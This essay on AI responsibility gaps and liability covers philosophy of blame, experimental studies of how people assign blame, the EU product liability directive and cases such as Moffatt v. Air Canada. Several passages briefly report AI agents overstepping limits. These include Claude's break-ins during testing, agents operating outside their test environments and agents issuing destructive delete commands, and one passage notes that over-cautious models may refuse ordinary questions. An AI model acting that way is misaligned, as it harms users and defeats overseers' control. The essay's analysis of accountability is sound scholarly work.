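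Matthias assumes that the machine cannot be responsible. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) also denies that it can be, but concludes that the responsibility gap is a "mirage" that appears when people credit a machine with partial agency. It holds that responsibility stays with designers, deployers and operators. But the fact that the machine cannot be responsible doesn't show that anyone else can be. To answer Matthias, a critic has to show that the people had enough control and foresight, or that they needed less than he thinks.

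### Foreseeing a failure and foreseeing its kind

The company's engineers can't say what the agent will do with a request they have never seen, but they can say a good deal about many requests together. If the agent deletes the wrong folder with probability q on each request, and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong deletion in n requests is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.001, a customer who makes 100 requests has nearly a 10 per cent chance of losing a folder. The chance rises above 99 per cent over 5,000 requests, and a company that handles a million requests a day should expect about a thousand wrong deletions daily. The engineers can all foresee that people will lose folders, even though none of them can foresee the loss of this particular thesis.

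Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote. He says that even if 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly, errors are still possible, so statistics don't help to settle who is responsible. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. Hart's careless workman could not have predicted which pedestrian his rubble would hit, or whether it would hit anyone.

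Control works similarly. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon describe Johannes Himmelreich's argument about a military commander who sends out an autonomous weapon. She may not control a particular harm it causes, but she controls the risk of that harm because she decides whether to use the weapon. The makers of the student's agent control which folders it can reach and whether a deletion is final. They could make every deleted file recoverable for 30 days without understanding anything about the network.

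Matthias's examples also involve machines that keep learning after they are sold. Most of today's language-model agents keep the same parameters between updates, so a company can test the network its customers will use. But it can't test the agent on every web page, file listing and error message it will come across, and some failures may surprise even a careful team.

It is hard to say how broadly to define the kind of failure that developers should have foreseen. "Something might go wrong" is so broad that it would make them responsible for any accident. "It will delete a folder whose name breaks across two lines" is so narrow that almost nobody could have foreseen it. A sensible definition is specific enough that somebody could have used it to reduce the danger. The makers of the robot dog needed only to foresee that a heavy machine moving around a flat might hit a child, and to limit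 its speed, even if they didn't foresee that it would gallop.

### When ignorance is culpable

Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". It may be the more important one, because even if the engineers had no control over the deletion, they chose to release the agent knowing they couldn't explain its behaviour.

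Releasing something unexplained is not always wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and few people would call them reckless, because they had plenty of evidence about its effects. But an explanation helps people predict what will happen in conditions they haven't tested. A team that can't explain its agent has less reason to expect good test results to carry over to a new setting, so it needs wider tests, tighter limits on what the agent can reach, and better ways of undoing damage. How much of this it needs depends on what could go wrong, and a bad song recommendation does no serious harm.

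In an invented example, two developers each build an agent on a network they cannot explain. The first never tries the agent on long file paths, although an hour of testing would have shown that it often misreads them. The second runs thousands of varied tests, publishes the error rate and makes every deletion reversible for a month, but an unusual combination of settings causes the safeguard to fail and a thesis is lost. Only the first developer's ignorance seems culpable. He could easily have found out what he needed to know, he had good reason to look, and the answer should have changed what he did. A manager who cancelled the tests because the results might delay the release would be worse, since she would be choosing to stay ignorant.

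Rosen and Zimmerman's argument would probably excuse the careless developer if he sincerely thought the tests were unnecessary. Hart's standard, which depends on whether he could have taken reasonable care, seems more suitable for a trade where people can learn what careful work involves.

Much of the ignorance behind AI failures concerns the setup around the network rather than the network itself. Anyone with the right training could have checked beforehand what the PocketOS agent had access to and where the company kept its backups. Nobody could explain why the network produced the delete command, but that doesn't excuse not knowing what the command could delete.

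Users usually know less than developers. Coeckelbergh points out that Aristotle's list of things a person can be ignorant of includes the instrument she is using, a kind of ignorance philosophers have often overlooked. A judge may rely on software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend without knowing how it does so. Coeckelbergh calls this at least a troubling overreliance on AI, and possibly a blameworthy attempt to offload responsibility. But he notes that some people don't know they are using AI, and argues that blaming users achieves little unless someone helps them learn more.

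The student can't run a thousand tests. Suppose the company tells her, "The agent can make mistakes, so check its work." On Matthias's account, a manual makes an operator responsible by letting her predict what the machine will do. This warning doesn't let her predict that, and checking is useless once the folder is gone. A general warning mainly shows that the company expected failures, though she might share the blame if she ignored a clear instruction to make a backup.

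### Is an absence of blame a gap?

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that a responsibility gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. For example, nobody is to blame for the movements of the planets, but people don't regard this as a gap. Critics of Matthias can therefore deny either that responsibility is absent or that it is needed.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller deny that someone must be culpable for every harm an intelligent machine causes. They compare these machines with bridges, which occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. They think society can accept harm for which nobody is culpable if it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as it can, and sets the tolerance for failure as low as technology allows. They include the limit on each person's risk because counting only lives saved could justify imposing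 a large risk on a few people for everyone else's benefit.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that this argument nearly assumes what it needs to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what a careful AI developer should be able to foresee, and several companies may influence the same system. The criticism is fair, but it shows that people need better standards of care, not that such standards are impossible.

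In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that either the harm is blameless, or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who helped bring the machine into use. They think the real problem is how to build machines whose risks are morally acceptable. Their view gives plausible verdicts on the two developers: the careless one is indirectly to blame for the lost thesis, and the careful one may have been unlucky.

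Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is also more optimistic than Matthias. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, takes Königs to accept that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but to deny that these need be a problem. Champagne thinks this makes no sense, because calling something a gap already implies that something is missing. Champagne may be right about the phrase, but anyone who thinks a blameless accident is acceptable can stop calling it a gap, and the disagreement will remain.

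Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). As Oimann and Tollon explain, he draws on the philosopher Peter Strawson, who thought that being responsible depends on people's practices of holding one another responsible, through responses such as resentment and gratitude. Tigard stresses that these practices are varied and can change. If blame doesn't suit a case, people might still ask for an answer or demand that someone put things right.

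Matthias thinks a person must first meet certain conditions, such as control, before others may hold her responsible. Oimann and Tollon looked for writers who believed in a responsibility gap while accepting Strawson's order of explanation, and found none. Part of the dispute is therefore about responsibility in general rather than AI. Tigard's approach still needs some limit. Toddlers would not become blameworthy just because most people began to blame them for breaking things, so followers of Strawson usually add that a response must be fitting. It is hard to say whether blaming a developer is fitting without asking what she could have known and done.

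### More than one gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that these have different causes.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Everyone involved has a legitimate excuse | Nobody could individually have predicted or prevented a car crash |
| Moral accountability | People can't explain their own conduct to one another | A doctor can't explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to her patient |
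| Public accountability | Officials can't justify a decision to the public | A contractor won't disclose why its software made mistakes over welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | People don't recognise or carry out their duty to prevent harm | A manager sincerely believes that a product's side effects are not her concern |

Opacity contributes most directly to the doctor's problem, and also makes it harder to show that anyone was culpable. Better interpretability wouldn't help much with the contractor, who may understand the software well and refuse to discuss it, or with the manager, who isn't looking for an explanation. Large organisations produced such gaps long before neural networks, because many people each contributed a little to the result. The gaps also affect one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that if developers can routinely avoid blame, they have less reason to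 prevent harm.

They recommend designing technology and institutions together for "meaningful human control", so that a system responds to the relevant human reasons and the people around it can do their part. For the student's agent, this might mean that it asks her, in words she understands, before permanently deleting anything, and that someone at the company has the job of investigating complaints. This would prevent some failures and make it clearer whom to ask about others.

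### Owing someone an answer

Explanations matter partly because the people who build and use a system need to know what they are doing. Coeckelbergh argues that they also matter, perhaps mainly, because the people affected by a decision can rightly demand reasons for it. A banker who can't tell an applicant why the software recommended refusing her has failed her, even if the recommendation was sound. Similarly, an airline that can't explain a crash has failed the passengers' families.

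Coeckelbergh places this duty on people, not machines. An AI system needs to be transparent enough for the banker to give a good answer, but the answer doesn't have to include every step of the computation. People who ask for explanations rarely want the whole causal history, so he suggests asking those affected what they need to know. He also doubts whether society should allow systems, such as some military and financial ones, that always act too fast for anyone to ask "Why?" in time.

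Opacity affects some answers more than others. The company may be unable to tell the student why the network chose "thesis", but it can tell her why the agent could delete files without asking, what tests the company ran and what it has changed since. Those answers may be enough for her. But even a full account of why the bank bought the software would not tell the applicant why her application failed, so she couldn't correct a mistake or improve her chances next time.

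Kiener thinks people can owe an answer even when they are not at fault. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver shouldn't say that the death has nothing to do with him, and the parents can ask him to explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener calls this kind of responsibility strict moral answerability. He thinks a person has it if they caused or contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they could not have foreseen the accident and took proper care.

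In Kiener's main example, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, and so must any testers, designers and regulators who contributed to it and had a duty to guard against crashes. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap in it.

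This account suits opaque systems because Carol can answer for her part without explaining the network. But it may make too many people answerable. A contractor who rated a few hundred of the agent's practice answers may have contributed slightly to the student's loss, and Kiener assumes that everyone who helps develop AI has a general duty to guard against its risks. Yet it would be odd for the student to demand an answer from the contractor. Kiener can say that her obligation to answer is weaker than the lead engineer's, but he treats answerability itself as all or nothing.

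He also admits that abundance creates a dilemma, because people can't question everyone who contributed, and picking out one or two would be arbitrary. Kiener (2022) had earlier assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI creates gaps, and considered whether suitable people could close them at will by declaring themselves responsible. In the later paper he responds to the objection that saying "I take responsibility" can't create responsibility from nothing. He replies that the person was already answerable, and that by stepping forward she permits others to single her out.

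A head of engineering who volunteered to take responsibility would give the student someone to talk to, which matters a good deal after an automated apology. But a voluntary system works only if somebody volunteers, and a company could choose a junior employee to do it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) mentions Goetze's related proposal that people can bear vicarious responsibility because they are morally entangled with the technology. Similarly, a parent who apologises for a window her child broke doesn't usually decide first whether she wants to be responsible.

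### Could a gap be welcome?

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option wrongs or badly harms somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it may do everything right and still be troubled for years by the death of one of them. If a machine made the choice, she might be spared that burden.

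That is a benefit, but hospital managers would still have to choose the machine and the principles it should follow, so some of the burden would move to them. If the system were opaque, the dead patient's family might also not get the reasons Coeckelbergh thinks they are due. And the argument doesn't apply to most failures, because they involve no tragic choice. For example, the agent that deleted the thesis could have left the folder alone without harming anyone.

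### Blaming the nearest person, or the machine

Danaher had earlier used the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want someone to blame but can't find a suitable target. They may then look for a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish described one common result as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system may take the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

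In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how such an operator feels. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one, depending on their group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

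Afterwards, participants rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale. Those with one available action felt less responsible than every other group. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. All groups rated the developer similarly. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI did not change either, but the detailed results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

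In this experiment, the restriction also improved participants' decisions, and therefore safety, only when it left them a single action and so almost nothing to decide. A company that keeps a person in that position may reasonably want her to watch for emergencies, but it can't fairly treat her as the one who chose. The study measured feelings after a simulated crash, so it doesn't show how much responsibility the overseers had. Still, their feelings fit the view that responsibility requires some control. As Faas and colleagues point out, a designer could exploit those feelings by adding a pointless second option to make the overseer feel responsible.

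In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) describes the opposite error, in which the machine is blamed and the people behind it are not. He examines the safety frameworks that AI companies publish and the laws that refer to them. He argues that by listing dangers such as a model evading control or undermining its safeguards, these documents treat the model as the source of its failures. But people wrote the text it learned from, ranked its outputs, drew up its guiding principles and set the thresholds for testing it. In his view, people who call a model rogue are presenting "a gap in human judgment" as something the machine did.

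Singhal wants incident reports to record who made the decision, as well as what the model did. OpenAI's framework, for example, treats a model's ability to copy itself as a concern whether the model acts on its own initiative or on someone's instructions. He objects that this leaves out the person who gave the instructions. His objection seems fair for reports on actual incidents, but less so for laboratory tests, where researchers have good reason to measure what a model can do regardless of who might ask.

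Tracing a failure to everyone who shaped the model could also leave nobody to blame. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), responsibility for AI agents may become so diffuse that it loses its force. Singhal partly avoids this by holding people to account based on their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. The executive who approved the release probably had all three, while a stranger whose old forum post ended up in the training data had none. Describing what the model did also needn't hide people's part in the failure. The published accounts of Claude's break-ins during testing, for example, mentioned the human misunderstanding behind them.

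### Whom do people blame?

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues gave different groups the same stories, with either a human or a machine as the main character. In one, a tsunami threatens a town, and a politician or an algorithm tries to save everyone instead of saving half. The rescue fails and many people die. Participants judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician. Across many such stories, the researchers concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, people may blame an opaque system for a terrible result before asking how careful its makers were.

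*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) looked more closely at how people divide blame. In five online studies, participants in Britain and the United States read about an AI system and a user whose actions led to bank accounts being hacked, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. A different group of roughly 50 to 85 people read each version below.

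| What happens in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells the AI to hack bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| A user asks the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells a person to hack bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks a person to make money, and he chooses hacking | 94 | 25 |

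Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the illegal method, but when one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, they blamed the human more in either role. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well as its method made almost no difference. The user who had only asked for money still received a blame rating of about 50.

In another study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the security tests. Participants gave the two developers similar ratings for causing the harm and for blame, so they seem to have treated avoidable ignorance much like knowledge. They thought the developer who had seen the test results was better able to foresee the outcome than the user who ordered the hacking. The researchers suggest that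 participants were thinking of a general danger rather than this particular hack. Matthias dismissed that general kind of foresight. However, both developers had clearly done something wrong, and the study didn't include a careful developer who couldn't explain the system, so it doesn't show whether people accept opacity as an excuse.

Adding the developer hardly changed the ratings of the AI but lowered those of the user, who had also left the system unsupervised in the version with the skipped tests. The user's blame rating also fell when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The average dropped from 50 to 28, even though the user made the same harmless request as before.

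For Matthias, such ratings are only evidence of what people believe about responsibility. They matter more on Strawson's view, but a response still has to be fitting, and it is hard to see how dividing the software into two parts could make the user less blameworthy. A company's description of its product could therefore change whom the public blames, even if nobody involved had acted differently.

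## How does the law assign liability when no one decided on the harm?

A driver who glances at her phone and hits a cyclist usually did not decide to hit anyone. The cyclist can still make her pay if he proves that she drove less carefully than a reasonable driver would have and that this caused his injury. Much of private law, under which people sue one another for compensation, does not require that anyone chose the harm. Some rules, including many on hacking, do require intention, and they raise separate problems.

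### One lost thesis, three claims

Suppose the student takes her laptop, which has a full disk, to a repair shop and tells the technician that he can delete "thesis_old". He passes this on to an AI agent that the shop rents from a software company. The agent deletes "thesis" instead, and the student has no other copy.

She could sue for negligence. She would have to show that the shop or the software company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable business would have, and that this caused her loss. In California, according to the Legislature's analysis of a recent bill, people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". The technician may have been careless in running the agent on a disk he had not backed up, and the company in never testing long file paths. In some countries she might also have to argue that negligence law compensates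 for lost data.

In a product liability claim against the maker, she would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her loss, but in Europe she would not have to prove that anyone at the company had been careless. In the United States, courts often judge a product's design by weighing its risks against the cost of avoiding them, which brings the claim closer to negligence.

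Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If the technician had carelessly typed the wrong folder name himself, the shop would have to pay even if it had trained him well. But an AI agent is not an employee, and it cannot commit a legal wrong because it is not a legal person. The student would therefore have to show that the technician used the agent carelessly, or persuade a court to treat the agent as an employee.

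| Claim | Whom she sues | What she must prove | What she need not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The shop or the software company | It took too little care, and this caused her loss | That anyone foresaw the loss of this particular thesis |
| Product liability | The software company | The agent was defective, and the defect caused her loss | That the company was careless (in Europe) |
| Vicarious liability | The shop | The technician was careless while doing his job, and this caused her loss | That the shop hired or trained him badly |

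None of these claims requires her to prove that the agent chose to delete her thesis, or that it didn't.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) want to extend this approach to areas of law where intentions do matter, such as free speech and copyright. They think AI programs have no intentions, at least not in the way people do. A company might therefore escape liability that depends on intention by handing the work to a program.

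They propose using objective standards, which judge conduct without considering what the person actually intended. A court can treat someone as having intended the foreseeable consequences of their actions, or it can require a certain level of care. Contract law already works similarly, since what counts is what a reasonable person would have taken the other side to mean.

Ayres and Balkin compare an AI program to an agent who acts on someone else's behalf. They want the people and companies that design, train, supply and use the program to meet the standard of care, and they don't want anyone to sue the program itself. They also hold that replacing a person with a program should not reduce the care anyone owes. For example, if a firm's human advisers owe clients the highest standard of care, the firm owes the same when software gives the advice.

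Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's mental states mainly to protect their freedom. An American politician who sues a newspaper for defamation has to prove that it knew its story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Otherwise, journalists might avoid true stories for fear of making an honest mistake. A program has no such freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence, but the company behind it can. A developer that feared lawsuits might make its model refuse ordinary questions about politicians, and readers would lose accurate answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that readers' interest in hearing a story doesn't protect a human speaker who knowingly or recklessly defames someone, so it shouldn't justify a more lenient standard for a program, but this doesn't fully answer the worry about over-cautious companies.

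One of their examples is a language model that invents a list of crimes when a user asks what crimes someone has committed. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it doesn't research a story before publishing it. The developers should take reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering outputs, testing the model and updating it when problems appear. A warning to users would not make up for a careless design. If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each would owe care appropriate to its role. A user would have to take reasonable steps to check the list before publishing it.

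A court may reach a different result if it compares a program with a human agent rather than with a product. If it judged the repair shop's software as it would a human assistant, the student would probably win, because a careful assistant deletes only the folder the customer named. If it judged the software's design, she might lose to a company that had tested it thoroughly and reduced such errors to one in 10,000. Ayres and Balkin use both comparisons, and they allow for negligence, strict liability or a higher duty depending on the job the program does. But their principle that replacing a person with a program should not reduce anyone's duty seems to favour the student, because the shop would have had to pay if its technician had made the same mistake.

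The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company is responsible for what its human writers publish and is bound by contracts its staff sign. If companies could use "faulty AI" as an excuse, he argues, they would have a reason to replace people with software even where the software did the job worse.

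### The harm that reasonable care leaves behind

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a rough formula for reasonable care. Someone is negligent if they leave out a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong folder once in every 1,000 requests and the average loss is €500. The expected loss is then 50 cents per request. Keeping deleted files for 30 days would cost 2 cents per request and prevent nine-tenths of the losses, which is worth 45 cents. A company that didn't do this would be negligent.

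Having a person check every deletion would prevent at most the remaining 5 cents of expected loss per request, but it might cost €2 per request. By Hand's formula, the company can reasonably skip the check. If it handles a million requests a day, about 100 people a day will still lose €500 each, and if the company has been careful in other ways, none of them will have a good negligence claim against it. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises this problem. If reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties, companies and users have to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework.

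Strict liability would make the company pay the €50,000 a day. It still wouldn't hire people to check every deletion, because compensating the victims would be far cheaper. But the company could recover the money by charging 5 cents more per request, while the student has nobody to share her loss with. The higher price would also discourage people from using the agent for tasks that weren't worth the risk. And paying for every loss would give the company a reason to look for cheap precautions that no judge would think of requiring. This last argument is especially strong for opaque systems, because the developer can find out what might make them safer much more easily than a court can.

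The best argument against strict liability is that it can discourage people from switching to something safer. Suppose a program misses fewer tumours than doctors do, but a hospital has to pay for every tumour the program misses, whereas it pays for those its doctors miss only if they were negligent. The hospital might save money by keeping the doctors. Legislators could avoid this by making the hospital strictly liable in both cases, though few would want to. Simpson and Müller's comparison with bridges doesn't settle whether liability should be strict, because a society can accept that nobody is culpable for a collapse and still decide that the victims should be compensated.

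### How opacity gets in the way of proof

Someone who sues for negligence has to identify what the defendant did wrong. According to a paper from the Council of the European Union (2024), the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI may make it difficult or "prohibitively expensive" for victims to find the liable person and prove their claim. The student might have to pay an expert more than a court would award her, and the expert would need access to a system owned by the company she is suing.

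Causation is even harder to prove. Suppose she learns that the company never tested long file paths. A test would probably have revealed the fault in time if the agent deleted her thesis because it misread the path, but it would have made no difference if the deletion was an unlucky random draw. So even if a court doesn't need to decide whether the agent made a choice, it may need to know which process produced the command.

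Courts in civil cases usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. Suppose ten customers lost folders, and a test the company carelessly skipped would have prevented four of the losses, but nobody can tell which four. Each customer can show only a 40 per cent chance that the company's carelessness caused her loss, so all ten lose their cases, even though it caused four of the losses. If the test would have prevented six, all ten might win. If the system were transparent, an engineer could examine each case and determine whether the test would have prevented the loss.

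### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* reduces this difficulty for consumers. It replaces a 1985 directive and will apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It defines software as a product, whether or not customers pay for it, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. A student's thesis would probably qualify, as would family photographs like Davidov's. Baude's lecture notes would not, because he used them for work, and a company such as PocketOS could not claim for its database. The student could recover the money the deletion cost her, such as a data-recovery firm's fee. National law would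 determine whether she could also claim for distress.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and how any ability to keep learning after release affects it. So a company that advertises its agent as safe to leave alone with a customer's files will find it harder to defend the agent if it deletes the wrong ones. It is less clear whether a well-tested agent is defective if it makes one wrong deletion in 10,000 requests, since people may not be entitled to expect perfection.

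The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The student might obtain test results, logs and other customers' complaints. But the company can disclose only what it has, and if its own engineers can't explain the deletion, she won't be able to work out the cause from the network's parameters.

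That is why the rules on burden of proof matter more for opaque systems. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence when it has to.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction, during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances, caused the damage.

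If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, the injured person only has to show that the defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

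An agent that is told to delete one folder and deletes another seems a good example of an obvious malfunction. "Malfunction" has a wider meaning here than in philosophical discussions, since the student could rely on the presumption even if the agent had compared the folders and chosen the wrong one. The ten customers would also be better off, because they would not have to show that a missing test caused their losses. Each would only have to show that the agent's tendency to delete the wrong folder caused hers, which is true for all ten.

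Two of the defences are relevant to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. The programmer of Matthias's learning lift could say that the lift learned its faulty behaviour after the sale. Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose later. But the manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect is due to software, or a lack of safety updates, within its control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. Most companies that sell AI agents can update them at any time, so the programmer's excuse would rarely work.

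The other defence protects a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A neural network's opacity doesn't seem to be enough to establish this defence, because engineers can discover by testing that an agent deletes the wrong folders, even if they don't know why. The defence is more plausible for a failure that appears only in a rare combination of circumstances. Member states can remove the defence for specific categories of products if they show that doing so is proportionate and serves the public interest.

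The company can't exclude its liability to the student by contract, so a notice telling users to check the agent's work would not remove that liability. A court could still reduce her compensation if the loss was partly her own fault, for example if she had ignored a clear request to make a backup. If a defective network from another developer caused the agent's defect, both companies could be liable, and she could claim the whole loss from either one.

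### Where the rules stand in December 2026

A directive requires governments to change their laws, and an individual generally can't rely on it against a private company until her country has changed its law. The German parliament passed its law in early October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December and lets consumers claim for lost data. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) found that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

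The 1985 rules still apply to products that reached the market before the change. Companies update their models every few months, so courts will probably have to decide when an updated agent counts as a new product.

The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

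Neither argument fully addresses the problem. A consumer harmed by a faulty AI product will soon have much the same claim as the charger's owner. The AI Act sets rules for companies but gives victims no general right to compensation. A new directive would most help those the product rules leave out, such as a business that lost its customer records to a rogue command and must prove fault under national law.

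### "The AI did it"

Several lawmakers, courts and officials have refused to let companies shift blame onto their software. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, adopted through a bill called AB 316, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

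The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". It doesn't make anyone liable, so the student would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer therefore can't argue that it isn't liable because the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Lawyers may use much of the same evidence to make the second argument. If they do, how much AB 316 changes will depend on how broadly courts describe the kind of harm a developer should have foreseen.

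Air Canada made an argument similar to the forbidden one in a small-claims case in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied for the discount, which the airline refused.

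In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". News reports often attribute that last phrase to Air Canada. Rivers considered the chatbot part of the airline's website and awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares.

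Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need any to find that the airline had failed to take reasonable care. It based that finding on the fact that the chatbot contradicted the airline's own web page and the airline could not explain why customers should have trusted one more than the other. It did not ask what tests the airline had run or whether better ones would have caught the error. If other courts infer carelessness this readily from a wrong answer, negligence will come close to strict liability for companies that use chatbots to speak to customers. But a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, and a better-prepared airline might have defended itself by showing how carefully it had tested the system.

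The Munich regional court went further in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), one summary had falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams. On 28 May 2026, the court held Google directly liable (LG München I, 2026). It treated the summaries as Google's own content, so the company could not use the legal protections for search engines and for services that host other people's material.

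PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the court's reasons. The AI Overviews use their own wording, and they contained claims found in none of the sources. The court also reasoned that treating them as ordinary search results would leave people without a remedy against machine-generated falsehoods. This worry resembles Véliz's, and it is a good reason for a court to prefer one liability rule to another, because liability rules exist partly to protect people.

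The court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order was preliminary, and Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). German courts can order someone to stop an infringement without finding fault, but they usually require fault before they award damages. The judgment therefore gives stronger support to people who want a false summary removed than to people who want compensation. SKW Schwarz, a law firm, compares the judgment with another German decision that took a different approach, and finds that in both cases much depended on whether the AI's output counted as the provider's own statement.

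Schneier estimates how many faulty summaries Google could be liable for. If about 10 per cent of its summaries contain mistakes and people make five trillion searches a year, Google produces roughly 16,000 faulty summaries every second. The true figure must be lower, because not every search produces a summary. Most mistakes harm nobody, but some will almost certainly defame people.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer-protection agency, took a similar position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson criticised companies for describing AI agents in human terms to shield themselves from liability. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, Ferguson said, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" He thinks the FTC should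 enforce existing law before anyone writes new rules for AI. The agency has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR over recent incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

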